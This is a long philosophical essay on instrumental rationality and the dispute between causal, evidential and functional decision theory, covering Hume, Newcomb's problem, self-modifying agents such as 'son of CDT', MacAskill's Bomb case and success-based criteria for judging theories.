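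It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone disposed *never* to take the means to anything has no ends. If Nora never ate when hungry or moved her hand away from a flame, we would have no grounds for saying that she wanted anything, and her afternoon on the sofa would not be irrational. This is the constitutive answer to why we must take the means to our ends, and it allows for occasional lapses. Hull says something similar about belief, that an agent needs some commitment to truth and valid inference, but much less than a full one.

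The constitutive reply explains why people generally take the means to their ends, but not what is wrong with failing to do so once. Korsgaard thinks that a person makes herself into a single agent by sticking to her ends, and would not exist as an agent if every distraction could make her abandon them. Finlay points out that if only persistent failure has this result, the occasional failure is harmless, like not brushing one's teeth one night. He also asks why someone couldn't reasonably choose not to be an agent of that kind.

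He explains Nora's failing relative to her desire. He thinks every "ought" presupposes some end. Relative to her desire for relief, she ought to see the dentist, and missing the appointment is bad, whatever else she wants. A relativist can accept this without accepting any norm that binds Nora regardless of her desires. And since none of her other desires favours staying on the sofa, she would struggle to find a point of view from which to defend herself.

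### Does "if you want X, do Y" only report a fact?

On Finlay's account, ordinary advice mostly informs people about means to their ends. If he tells someone who wants to read a modern defence of rationalism that she should try Korsgaard, he is telling her about a means, not commanding her to care about means. Richard Ngo, who disputed Garfinkel's example about meat and protein, defended much the same view in the comments on *Realism and Rationality*.

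Garfinkel had complained that some people infer "just do what you want" from the claim that nothing is commanded. He says in the post that they might as well conclude that we should "just open up souvenir shops". Ngo denied that people who say "if you want X, do Y" usually mean anything normative, though he did not defend the inference. Like the directions to the bakery, "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" can be true, and a person can say it without endorsing murder. Ngo treated "You should go to Spain if you want to go to Spain" as an exception, because it gives no information about how to get there and so sounds like encouragement.

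The murder example seems right, and it shows that an "if" clause can turn a "should" into a report about what works. Garfinkel granted that people sometimes speak this way. His better example was about Bayesianism, the view that people should update their degrees of belief by the rules of probability. Suppose someone says that Bayesian updating converges on the truth given unlimited evidence and computing power, *so* anyone who wants to understand the world should be a Bayesian. An opponent might accept the mathematics but object that our lives are finite, and that we should prefer a rule that makes us less likely to be badly wrong about important things. This objection would make no sense if "should be a Bayesian" merely restated the claim about convergence.

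Ngo replied that the speaker tacitly assumes that approximations to Bayesianism also work well for people with limited computing power, which is another factual claim. He also gave the example of jumping off a cliff without a parachute. This may be a quick way to feel excited, but "if you want to feel excited, you should jump" is false, because listeners assume that the person also wants to live. So a "should" claim can say more than the stated fact, because it can also assume further facts or the usual goals.

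This explains many cases, perhaps including the protein one, but not all. The Bayesian and her cautious opponent could agree about how each rule performs for creatures like us, and both want to understand the world, yet disagree about whether a better average is worth a greater chance of serious error. If we say that they want slightly different things, we are inferring a difference in goals from the disagreement it was supposed to explain. Nora's case is also awkward for Ngo. A friend who tells her that she should see the dentist if she wants the pain to stop isn't informing her of anything. Finlay would say that the friend is prodding her, and that people easily mistake a prod for a command of reason.

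On Ngo's translation, "If you want money, take both boxes" might report that taking both would cause the agent to have $1,000 more, while "If you want money, take one box" might report that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Both reports are true, and Carla and Edith accept both. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* treats the question of how someone can achieve what she wants as theoretical, because it is about what is the case. But here the question has two true answers, which favour different acts.

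### Causes and signs as means

Suppose that the instrumental principle does bind everyone. It still may not tell us which decision theory to follow. Nobody has to ask what a means is in Nora's case, because pulling the tooth would cause her relief, and learning that the dentist had pulled it would be excellent evidence that relief was coming. In Newcomb's problem, a means could be an act that helps to cause the end or an act that makes the end likely given that one performs it. (A supporter of FDT could offer a third reading, on which a means is an output of one's decision procedure on which the end depends.)

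The principle is also less informative than it looks, even if we settle what "means" means, because it concerns only *necessary* means. If Carla's end is to get the million, the only causally necessary means is taking the opaque box, which she does whichever option she chooses. So on the causal reading, one-boxing violates the principle only if her end is to get all the money in both boxes. On the evidential reading, one-boxing would be necessary for the million if the predictor were never wrong, but at 99% accuracy an agent who takes both boxes might still get it. Decision theories go further than the principle because they rank options by how much good to expect from them. Finlay doubts that we are always rationally required to take the most efficient means, though he allows that it may be irrational to take an inferior one for no reason.

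A supporter of CDT will repeat that a means is a cause, and Finlay writes as though this were so. For him, a means is an action that may result in the end, and turning on the light is a means to seeing the kitten because it is causally responsible for seeing it. Ordinary usage mostly agrees. Nobody would call giving up gum a means to a healthy throat if a gene caused both the chewing and the abscesses. The definition needs a small change to include acts that make up an end, since a committee member's raised hand is her vote, not a cause of it. Even with that change, leaving $1,000 on the table is not a means to a million that is already in the other box.

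Edith can still do without the word, and say that causal means are only the usual way to pursue an end. The supporter of CDT then has to show that the compulsory principle is the causal one, and the arguments that the principle is compulsory don't help him much. Dreier's argument shows that an agent needs some disposition that leads from her ends to her acts, and Edith has one. According to the constitutive reply, someone who never takes means has no ends, but Edith sees dentists, catches trains and saves money. It would be strange to say that she loses her ends when she meets a predictor.

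Ngo mentioned, without endorsing it, a stronger constitutive view on which words like "goals" and "beliefs" make sense only when applied to Bayesians with utility functions. He noted that this is close to normative realism because it leaves only one possible theory, although it makes no claim about what anyone should do. A similar view about causal reasoning would favour CDT. But people who make the choices Allais described plainly have goals even though they violate expected utility theory, so having a goal can't require following one exact theory.

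That leaves Hampton's appeal to how hard the principle is to deny. This appeal relies on examples like Nora's, in which the causal and evidential readings agree. If Nora is irrational, it may be because she ignores something that would cause her relief, or something that would make relief nearly certain. The gum case is better evidence for the causal reading, since most people would chew. But the tickle defence lets a supporter of EDT chew too, so even this case doesn't settle what the principle requires of Edith.

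### Did Hume accept the principle?

Hume himself may have recognised no instrumental norm. He argues that passions can't be contrary to reason because they don't represent anything, and he applies this argument to volitions and actions too. Finlay infers that Hume was committed to denying that Nora's inaction is contrary to reason, although Finlay knows of no passage where Hume explicitly says so. Hampton took Hume's remark about preferring one's own lesser good to mean that people can knowingly neglect the means to what they most want, and accused him of contradicting himself about whether this is possible. Finlay thinks this reading is uncharitable.

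In *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argued that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reasoning, including reasoning about means, and so was not an instrumentalist. The economist Robert Sugden reached a similar conclusion in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006). He reads Hume as an empirical psychologist who explained how people choose but gave no account of which choices are rational. Hume says that when we expect pain or pleasure from an object, our aversion or attraction spreads to the things that reason shows us are its causes and effects. On Sugden's reading, this is a regularity of human nature, so if Nora's aversion to pain doesn't make her want to see the dentist, her mind works unusually, but she hasn't made a mistake.

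A relativist who follows Hume this far can answer Hampton by giving up the principle. She then has to read step 4 as psychology too. The claim that an agent chooses a decision theory on the basis of her desires would describe what will move the agent, without advising her. CDT and EDT would likewise describe two ways a desire can spread, from the money to what would cause it or from the money to what would be a sign of it. Hume's own account fits Carla well, but it would seem to need some further mechanism to explain why Edith leaves the $1,000 behind, since doing so is neither a cause nor an effect of the million being in the other box.

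## An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule

People rarely choose a decision theory deliberately, but a computer program that can edit its own code could. Suppose Carla is such a program. She still follows CDT and wants only money. She will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will examine her tonight to make his forecast. This afternoon she can replace her decision rule with any other.

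If Carla keeps CDT, she will take both boxes tomorrow, and the predictor will probably foresee this, so she expects $11,000. If she installs a rule that takes only the opaque box, he will probably foresee that instead, and she expects $990,000. Installing the new rule causes an expected gain of $979,000, so CDT recommends that she stop following CDT. But if the predictor made his forecast yesterday, nothing she installs can change what is in the box. A one-boxing rule would then certainly cost her $1,000, so CDT recommends that she keep CDT.

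Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. He expects supporters of CDT to concede that their theory is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, whatever they think follows from that.

### Son of CDT

Carla doesn't need to know which problems she will face, because she can install a general rule. Supporters of FDT call the rule that a follower of CDT would install "son of CDT". *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the online reference site Arbital, describes an agent who gains the power to rewrite herself at 7am. At 9am a predictor will forecast her choice from a scan of her brain. She wants her later self to take one box if he scans her at 8am, because her rewriting affects what he finds, but both boxes if he scanned her at 6am. He forecasts her choice equally well in either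 case, because he expects her to rewrite herself and correctly works out what rule she will be using. The only difference is whether her rewriting helps cause his forecast.

So son of CDT reasons much as FDT does about any prediction or copy that is causally downstream of the rewrite, and as CDT does about everything else. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any successors the new agent writes keep the time of the original rewrite as their cut-off.

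The cut-off gives odd results when the agent plays against a copy of herself. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a follower of CDT can rewrite herself before she is copied, she installs cooperation, because the copy will then cooperate too and she will get 2 instead of 1. If she has already been copied, she installs defection, which gets her 1 more than cooperation would, whatever the copy does. But the copy has the same code and the same opportunity to rewrite it, so it also installs defection, and they get 1 each.

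Son of CDT can also lose money to a blackmailer. Suppose a researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both him and the agent at least $150 million unless she pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, and releases it only if he is sure she will pay. If she can rewrite herself before he reads her code, she rewrites herself to refuse, and he leaves her alone. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, he has already read her original code and worked out how she will rewrite it. Rewriting can no longer affect his forecast, and if the virus is already out, refusing would cost her at least $50 million more than paying. So she rewrites herself to pay, and he releases the virus.

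The claim that son of CDT is FDT with a cut-off isn't a theorem. Yudkowsky notes that he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utility of whole algorithms. Which decision rule Carla should install also depends on what she expects to encounter. If she expected someone to reward agents who always choose the first option in alphabetical order, installing that rule might be her best choice under CDT.

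### Using one rule to choose another

Carla needed more than a desire for money to choose her new rule. She also needed to know what each rule would cause, and she needed to use CDT, on which those effects are what matter to the choice.

Suppose Edith can rewrite herself too, and that the predictor made his forecasts about both women yesterday. Each must now install either a one-boxing rule or a two-boxing rule, and this choice is itself a Newcomb problem. Carla installs the two-boxing rule because it will make her $1,000 richer whatever is in the box. Edith works out that if she installs the one-boxing rule, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and filled the box, so she installs that rule. The two women have the same desires and agree about every fact, but they choose different rules because they started with different decision theories.

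This leads to a circularity objection to step 4 of the relativist's argument. The relativist says that an agent can choose a decision theory only in light of her desires. But to choose anything in light of her desires, she needs some way of getting from desires to a choice, and that is already a decision theory. Giving her a second theory for choosing among theories doesn't help, since she would need a third to choose the second.

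A relativist can reply that an agent needs some standard before she can choose between standards. Carla's programmer gave her CDT, as evolution and upbringing give people their habits of choice, and she uses it to decide whether to keep it. A realist looking for the correct decision theory also has to rely on her existing standards to recognise it, so the regress isn't a special problem for relativism.

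But given this reply, the relativist has to say that a choice of theory is relative both to the agent's desires and to the rule she starts with. The advice "Adopt the theory that best serves your desires" isn't neutral, because a theory could serve Carla's desires through what adopting it would cause or through what adopting it would indicate.

### Theories that endorse themselves

Perhaps an agent can assess her starting rule after all, by checking whether it recommends itself. David Lewis applied a similar idea to belief in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a way of making estimates from evidence, and it can be used to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought nobody could fully trust a method that rated a rival higher, just as nobody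 could fully trust a consumer magazine that recommended a competing magazine.

CDT fails the corresponding test in Newcomb's problem, and EDT fails it in other problems. In Yudkowsky's example, half the subjects in a trial drink a soda that gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

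When Edith stands in front of the ice cream, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 under EDT and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But suppose she can bind herself to a flavour before she drinks anything. A decision made at that point is no evidence about which soda she will get, so binding herself to vanilla is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000, and to chocolate $500,000. She would therefore pay to replace her rule with one under which she eats vanilla. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she can't detect the desire that the soda gave her.

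A supporter of EDT can say that nothing has gone wrong, since only the later decision is evidence about the soda. A supporter of CDT can say that only a decision made before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky rejects both defences because an agent who makes a given choice gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. He thereby treats the agent's disposition as the thing to evaluate. FDT does roughly the same, but EDT and CDT reject this approach.

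FDT seems to do better, but *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) claims only that it is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems." The restriction to fair problems is necessary. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box case, a powerful being puts $1,000 in box A and $2,000 in box B, and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between them by alphabetical order. The being can read her mind, so taking box A to save her daughter won't satisfy it. Any agent who loved her daughter and could rewrite herself would install the alphabetical rule. So no theory that takes account of consequences can endorse itself in every case, and doing so would be a defect.

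Arbital counts a problem as fair if the results depend only on how an agent is disposed to behave, not on how she arrives at her behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but Alphabetical Box isn't. A supporter of CDT can propose a narrower standard, on which a problem is fair only if the results depend on what the agent actually does, not on anyone's forecast of it. Yudkowsky accepts that CDT endorses itself in every such problem. So each theory passes the test on the problems its own supporters consider fair. FDT passes on a much wider range of problems, which is an advantage if a theory should handle predictors. But a supporter of CDT thinks that predictors reward people for their dispositions, and that this is no guide to how to choose.

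Self-endorsement is also too easy to achieve. An agent who always takes the alphabetically first option will keep her rule if she chooses among decision theories by name, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal", "evidential" and "functional". Arbital and Yudkowsky both point this out, and Arbital accepts that coherence isn't enough to make a principle rational.

An agent's desires can also lead her to endorse her own decision theory. Yudkowsky imagines a follower of CDT who is so proud of reasoning causally that no sum of money would persuade her to stop. She is reflectively consistent, though he calls this trivial because it depends on her attachment to one way of thinking. A relativist might find it less trivial, because it means that what an agent wants partly determines whether she would keep her rule after examining it. If Carla valued reasoning causally at more than $979,000, she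 would not rewrite her code this afternoon.

### Criteria and procedures

Many supporters of CDT aren't troubled by Carla's rewriting, because they don't think of CDT as a piece of code. Garfinkel distinguishes two things that people call by the same name. A *criterion of rightness* is a claim about what makes a decision rational. On the causal criterion, a decision is rational only if it would cause the greatest expected gain. A *decision procedure* is a method or algorithm that an agent follows. The causal procedure outputs only decisions that meet the causal criterion.

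Someone can accept the causal criterion without wanting anybody to run the causal procedure. Installing a procedure is itself an act, so whether it is rational by the causal criterion depends on its effects. Carla acts rationally by this criterion when she replaces her code this afternoon, but if she then takes one box tomorrow, that later act is irrational by the same criterion. Utilitarians often say something similar about morality. They may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and also that people who calculate happiness before every act produce less of it than people who keep their promises out of habit.

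Parfit defends this combination in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit concludes that a true theory of rationality may tell people to make themselves act irrationally, and even to stop believing the theory. He argues that being self-effacing in this way doesn't make a theory false.

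The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends CDT on his blog, thinks it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says her later self would then be an automaton carrying out a plan rather than making a decision. If so, her one-boxing can't show that one-boxing is a rational choice. This seems right about a person who has swallowed a drug or hired a gunman to shoot her if she touches the second box. It is less convincing about an agent that follows son of CDT, because such an agent still considers the options, works out their expected utilities and picks the best by that theory's standard. If that doesn't count as deciding, it is unclear why Carla counted as deciding before she rewrote herself.

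Schwarz has also described a case in which, according to an attractive form of CDT, an agent can rationally choose a plan but can't rationally carry it out, even though she learns nothing relevant in between. Supporters of CDT can reply that a plan and its later steps are different options with different effects, but they have to give up the natural idea that a plan worth choosing is worth following.

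### Is self-replacement a mark against CDT?

In 2019 Garfinkel discussed this question online with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff helped to develop FDT. Bensinger thought that CDT's self-replacement counted heavily against it, because a person who follows CDT should, by CDT's own standard, abandon it for a rule that is an ugly patchwork. He imagined ten people who each preferred watching a film at home to voting, but who would all be better off if all ten voted. If one of them adopted son of CDT at twenty, she would take account of how alike the ten had become during the summer after her twentieth birthday, but ignore the whole childhood they had spent together.

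Garfinkel doubted that son of CDT would take account of such resemblances at all, since rewriting yourself doesn't change how your friends vote. His main objection, though, was that the argument against CDT lacks a premise. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Agents who run the causal procedure get less of what they want over their lives than agents who run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run whatever procedure will get them the most.
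3. So agents should not run the causal procedure.
4. If agents should not run a procedure, the matching criterion of rightness is false.
5. So the causal criterion is false.

Step 4 rules out self-effacing criteria, but a supporter of CDT need not accept it. Garfinkel granted that self-effacement is some evidence against a criterion, but he found another principle much more compelling, that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. By this principle, one-boxing is irrational once the predictor has filled the boxes. No criterion can satisfy both this principle and step 4. Garfinkel kept the principle because he found it more intuitive, and said he didn't know what people could appeal to besides intuition.

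Bensinger answered that a supporter of CDT must give up the attractive principle too. Son of CDT sometimes leaves the $1,000 on the table, so it makes things worse in the way that CDT was supposed to avoid, and it still pays the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail. He saw no reason to settle for son of CDT instead of adopting a theory like FDT outright. Garfinkel replied that the principle applies to decisions and doesn't rule out committing yourself now to decisions that will make things worse later. He added that "gets the most utility" is ambiguous. By definition, no rule that Carla could install does better than son of CDT on the causal measure. Only someone who already measures success in another way will say that it does worse.

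Garfinkel seems to be right that the argument needs step 4, but he may be relying too heavily on the wording of his principle. Another participant in the discussion suggested that "a rational person would not make a decision that definitely makes things worse" is about as appealing as Garfinkel's version, and it applies to the kind of person one should be as well as to single acts. If the intuition doesn't distinguish between the two, it supports the causal criterion less than Garfinkel thought.

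The same participant asked why anyone should expect a correct criterion at all. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable, and perhaps no criterion of rationality can meet all of our demands. Garfinkel replied that when demands conflict, it is often more natural to drop one of them and keep believing that something is correct. Someone who decides that God can't be all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good in a world with evil may stop believing that God is all-good and still believe in God. But believers usually have other reasons for believing in God. If our grounds for believing in a correct criterion are mostly intuitive principles like these, a conflict among them gives some support to relativism.

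### What should a designer build?

An AI designer is in much the same position as Carla this afternoon, except that she is writing a rule for something else. Garfinkel thought this makes the philosophical dispute less important for design than it looks. If predictors will examine the finished system, building a one-boxer causes them to fill the box, so a designer who accepts the causal criterion will build one. She will also make twins cooperate if they are going to meet in a prisoner's dilemma. She can do both without settling which criterion is correct, or whether any is.

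This also holds for designers who accept EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI investor that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the AI would pay him $100 million on request. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't. Once the request arrives, EDT recommends paying, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and $100 million is less than $150 million. But a designer who builds an AI that pays should expect it to lose $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An AI that refuses loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $0.6 million. A designer who follows EDT will therefore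 build the AI that refuses, as will designers who follow CDT and FDT.

Bensinger replied that choosing a theory to program into an AI had never been the main purpose of his colleagues' work. They thought the strange advice of CDT and EDT revealed gaps in people's understanding of how decision-making works, which they wanted to fill. Garfinkel doubted that normative claims would help with this, since learning that utilitarianism is true wouldn't teach anybody computer science.

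The theories don't always give designers the same advice. Suppose the predictor studied the *designer* last year and predicted from her habits which rule she would write. Her choice of rule can't affect what he did, so CDT now recommends building a two-boxer, while EDT and FDT recommend a one-boxer. Or suppose two designers who think alike are each building a system to play the prisoner's dilemma described above, with neither system able to read the other's code. Each designer thinks it 90% likely that the other will choose as she does. EDT values a cooperator at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a defector at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it recommends the cooperator. CDT recommends the defector, which scores one more point whatever the other designer has built. FDT also recommends the cooperator if the designers reach their decisions by the same procedure. Garfinkel allowed that there might be real differences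 of this sort, and in these cases a designer has to rely on one theory or another.

Developers train language models on large amounts of text rather than writing out a decision rule in advance, so anyone who wants to know whether a model favours CDT or EDT has to give it decision problems and record what it does. The results would help predict how copies of the model would treat one another. They would be much less useful for determining which theory is correct, because they show only a disposition, and Carla's disposition to take both boxes never settled whether she should. If models that reasoned better about uncontroversial problems also tended to favour one theory, a realist could count that as weak evidence for it, as she might count a majority among human experts. But models trained on the same books and forums don't provide independent evidence, and a relativist could attribute their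 agreement to that shared training.

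## The Bomb case: does success show which theory is correct?

Perhaps the amount of money Carla ends up with can settle whether she should take both boxes, even though her disposition to take them can't. How much money each theory's followers make is a descriptive fact. If the correct theory is the one whose followers get the most of what they want, reasoning can identify it, and step 3 of the relativist's argument is false.

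Supporters of FDT often argue this way. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, people who follow FDT get more utility than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion, and more than either in Parfit's hitchhiker case. In that case, a driver who is good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, CDT and EDT advise him to keep his money. The driver foresees this and leaves their followers in the desert. FDT advises paying, so its followers get a lift.

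### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, agrees with the spirit of judging theories by their success, but he thinks FDT does badly by that test. In his example, Bomb, an agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast her choice. The predictor would put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and nothing in it otherwise. Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

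Suppose the agent is Fiona, who follows FDT and values her life at V dollars. If her procedure outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly did too, and there is a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. The expected cost of outputting "left" is therefore V/10²⁴ dollars, while outputting "right" costs $100. So FDT recommends the left box whenever Fiona values her life at less than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

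Carla would take the right box, because the bomb is in the left box and nothing she does will remove it. Edith would take the right box too, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She has already seen the bomb, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the left box.

If a trillion trillion people like Fiona and as many like Carla went through the experiment, about one of the Fionas would find a bomb and burn to death. The others would find the left box empty and keep their $100. Nearly all the Carlas would find a bomb, pay $100 and live. The Fionas would do better on average across everyone who enters the experiment, but the Carlas would do better among those who find a bomb, because they would all survive and the one Fiona would die.

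FDT's recommendation depends partly on how confident Fiona is in the predictor. Suppose that before looking into the boxes she thought there was one chance in a thousand that the predictor had tossed a coin. Then, however she is disposed to choose, she has about one chance in two thousand of finding a bomb placed because of the toss, and FDT recommends the left box only if she values her life at less than $200,000. Real people should have at least that much doubt, so FDT would recommend paying the $100 for most of them. But MacAskill can rule out such doubts by stipulation, and his argument is about the case as he describes it.

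The case also depends on what the simulation saw. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box whatever the real agent does on seeing a bomb. Fiona could then conclude that the predictor had made her rare mistake, and she would take the right box. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the simulation saw a bomb as well. In that version, the commenter added, an agent might care only about her real self and not about a simulated copy. Such an agent would have reason to take the right box, but a theory like FDT rules this out because it makes an agent care about her copies.

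### Certain loss and good odds

MacAskill rests his case on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. This is close to Garfinkel's principle that a rational decision never definitely makes things worse. MacAskill argues that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well, in reply to the objection that nobody is completely certain of anything.

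The principle is very plausible in Bomb. It is less obvious in the hitchhiker case, where it implies that the man should keep his money once he reaches town. Many people think he should pay. They may be thinking of gratitude or a promise, so this is weak evidence against the principle, but it suggests that Bomb is an unusually favourable example. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares present a case in which, they say, the optimal act is causally dominated, so they are unlikely to accept a principle of this kind as a neutral starting point.

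Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories similar to FDT, answered MacAskill by explaining how he understands the claim of success. He prefers to state it for updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to every possible observation. She picks the policy with the highest expected utility by her *prior*, the probabilities she had before observing anything. By this standard, taking the left box is the best policy in Bomb. The Fiona who burns is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost, which doesn't show that the bet was bad.

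MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example. According to someone's prior, she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. She should clearly choose hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by her prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to like, which leads her to choose hummus. This answers the example. In most decisions, following the best policy and acting on what one now knows lead to the same choice, and they differ only where somebody's forecast depends on the policy.

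Demski also thinks that a description of a decision problem should say how agents get into it, because theories have to deal with the whole process. But an agent may not know how she got into a situation, and she still has to act. A supporter of CDT can accept everything Demski says about which policy had the best odds and still ask why those odds should matter to someone looking at a bomb. Demski's definition makes the claim of success clear and probably true, but it doesn't explain why this kind of success makes an act rational.

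It is also unclear whether the agent and the predictor run the same procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares the link between them to predicting a calculator. If you work out that a calculator will answer 76 when someone enters 34 + 42, your prediction and its answer both depend on the same function, addition. MacAskill replies to ideas of this kind with a foreign calculator that adds a minus sign to answers that would normally be positive and omits it from answers that would normally be negative. The machine computes the sum if the sign's meaning is reversed in that country, but something else if the sign means what it means here. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which algorithm the machine runs, so they don't determine whether the simulation ran Fiona's algorithm either. If he is right, there may be no fact about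 what FDT recommends in Bomb, let alone about how well its followers do.

### Which comparison?

MacAskill finds six measures of success in *Functional Decision Theory*, including lifetime utility, average utility if an agent faced the same problem repeatedly, and utility in possible worlds other than her own. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight senses of "better", three of which are enough to change which theory wins in Newcomb's problem.

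One way to compare one-boxing with two-boxing is to imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. If her programming would have made her take one box, the opaque box is full 99% of the time, so taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $991,000. If her programming would have made her take both, the averages are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. In either case, taking both is worth $1,000 more.

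A second comparison, among actual agents and without any miracles, gives the familiar result that one-boxing wins by $979,000.

In a third comparison, the miracle occurs earlier, when somebody specifies the agent's programming. If the predictor examined the finished agent, the result is the same as in the second comparison. But if he examined her designer, a miracle in the programming doesn't change what is in the box, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 again. Newcomb's problem is usually described without specifying whether he examined the agent or her designer.

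Garfinkel noted that a similar choice arises over how many agents to change. Suppose that twins who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both are cooperators and we change one into a defector, her payoff rises from 3 to 5, so defection looks better. If we change both, her payoff falls from 3 to 1, so cooperation looks better. A supporter of CDT thinks a twin should consider the first change, since she chooses only for herself, while a supporter of FDT thinks she should consider the second, since one procedure produces both choices.

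Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a case in which changing both looks much less natural. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this situation than followers of CDT. That is right if we change only the son's theory. If we also change the father's, the father stays childless and the son never exists.

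How well a theory's followers do also depends on what they care about. Schwarz points out that someone who wants to build agents that cooperate needn't give them FDT, because she could instead build followers of CDT who care about others. If each twin values the other's points as much as her own, she counts 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then better for her whatever her twin does, so CDT recommends it. Schwarz thinks that unselfish followers of CDT would do well in a world like ours, where predictors with boxes almost never turn up. A Humean can welcome this, because nobody can then rank the theories by success without knowing what the agents want. But it doesn't help the Humean with selfish twins, who want the same thing whichever theory they follow.

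### Fair problems

Followers of FDT would do worse than everybody else if a government burned them at the stake. So the claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals, like the claim that it endorses itself, covers only fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say informally that a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently, a supporter of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz sees another reading on which FDT does better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he calls this reading "tailored to FDT".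 MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems or say why it matters. He also thinks the claim begs the question, because two-boxers believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, and the dispute is about how to understand expected utility.

The objection is stronger against some uses of fairness than others. It seems reasonable to ignore a government that burns people for their views on decision theory, since it could just as easily punish people for holding any other theory. Fairness becomes a partisan notion when it has to count Newcomb's problem as a test of the agent rather than a gift to people the predictor happened to favour.

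Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what a parent would want. They say it would be wonderful news that your beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct. MacAskill answers that his hopes for his daughter would depend on what he knew. Suppose long-dead predictors had filled boxes for her. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would then take everything there was. A loving parent would therefore want her to follow one theory before looking into the boxes and another afterward. We would need a reason to say that one of these points of view determines what is rational.

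### Testing theories like medicines

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) is the most developed attempt to supply such a reason. Greene wants decision theorists to judge theories by their results, as pharmacists judge drugs, instead of deriving them from axioms. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if their answers match. Under standard game theory, the two answers are equivalent and the players should choose at random, which wins half the time. Real people do much better because most say heads. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

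An experiment varies one thing and observes what happens to another. Greene argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory the agent uses, theories that recommend taking one box earn far more. These are thought experiments, but their results follow from the description of the problem if we assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

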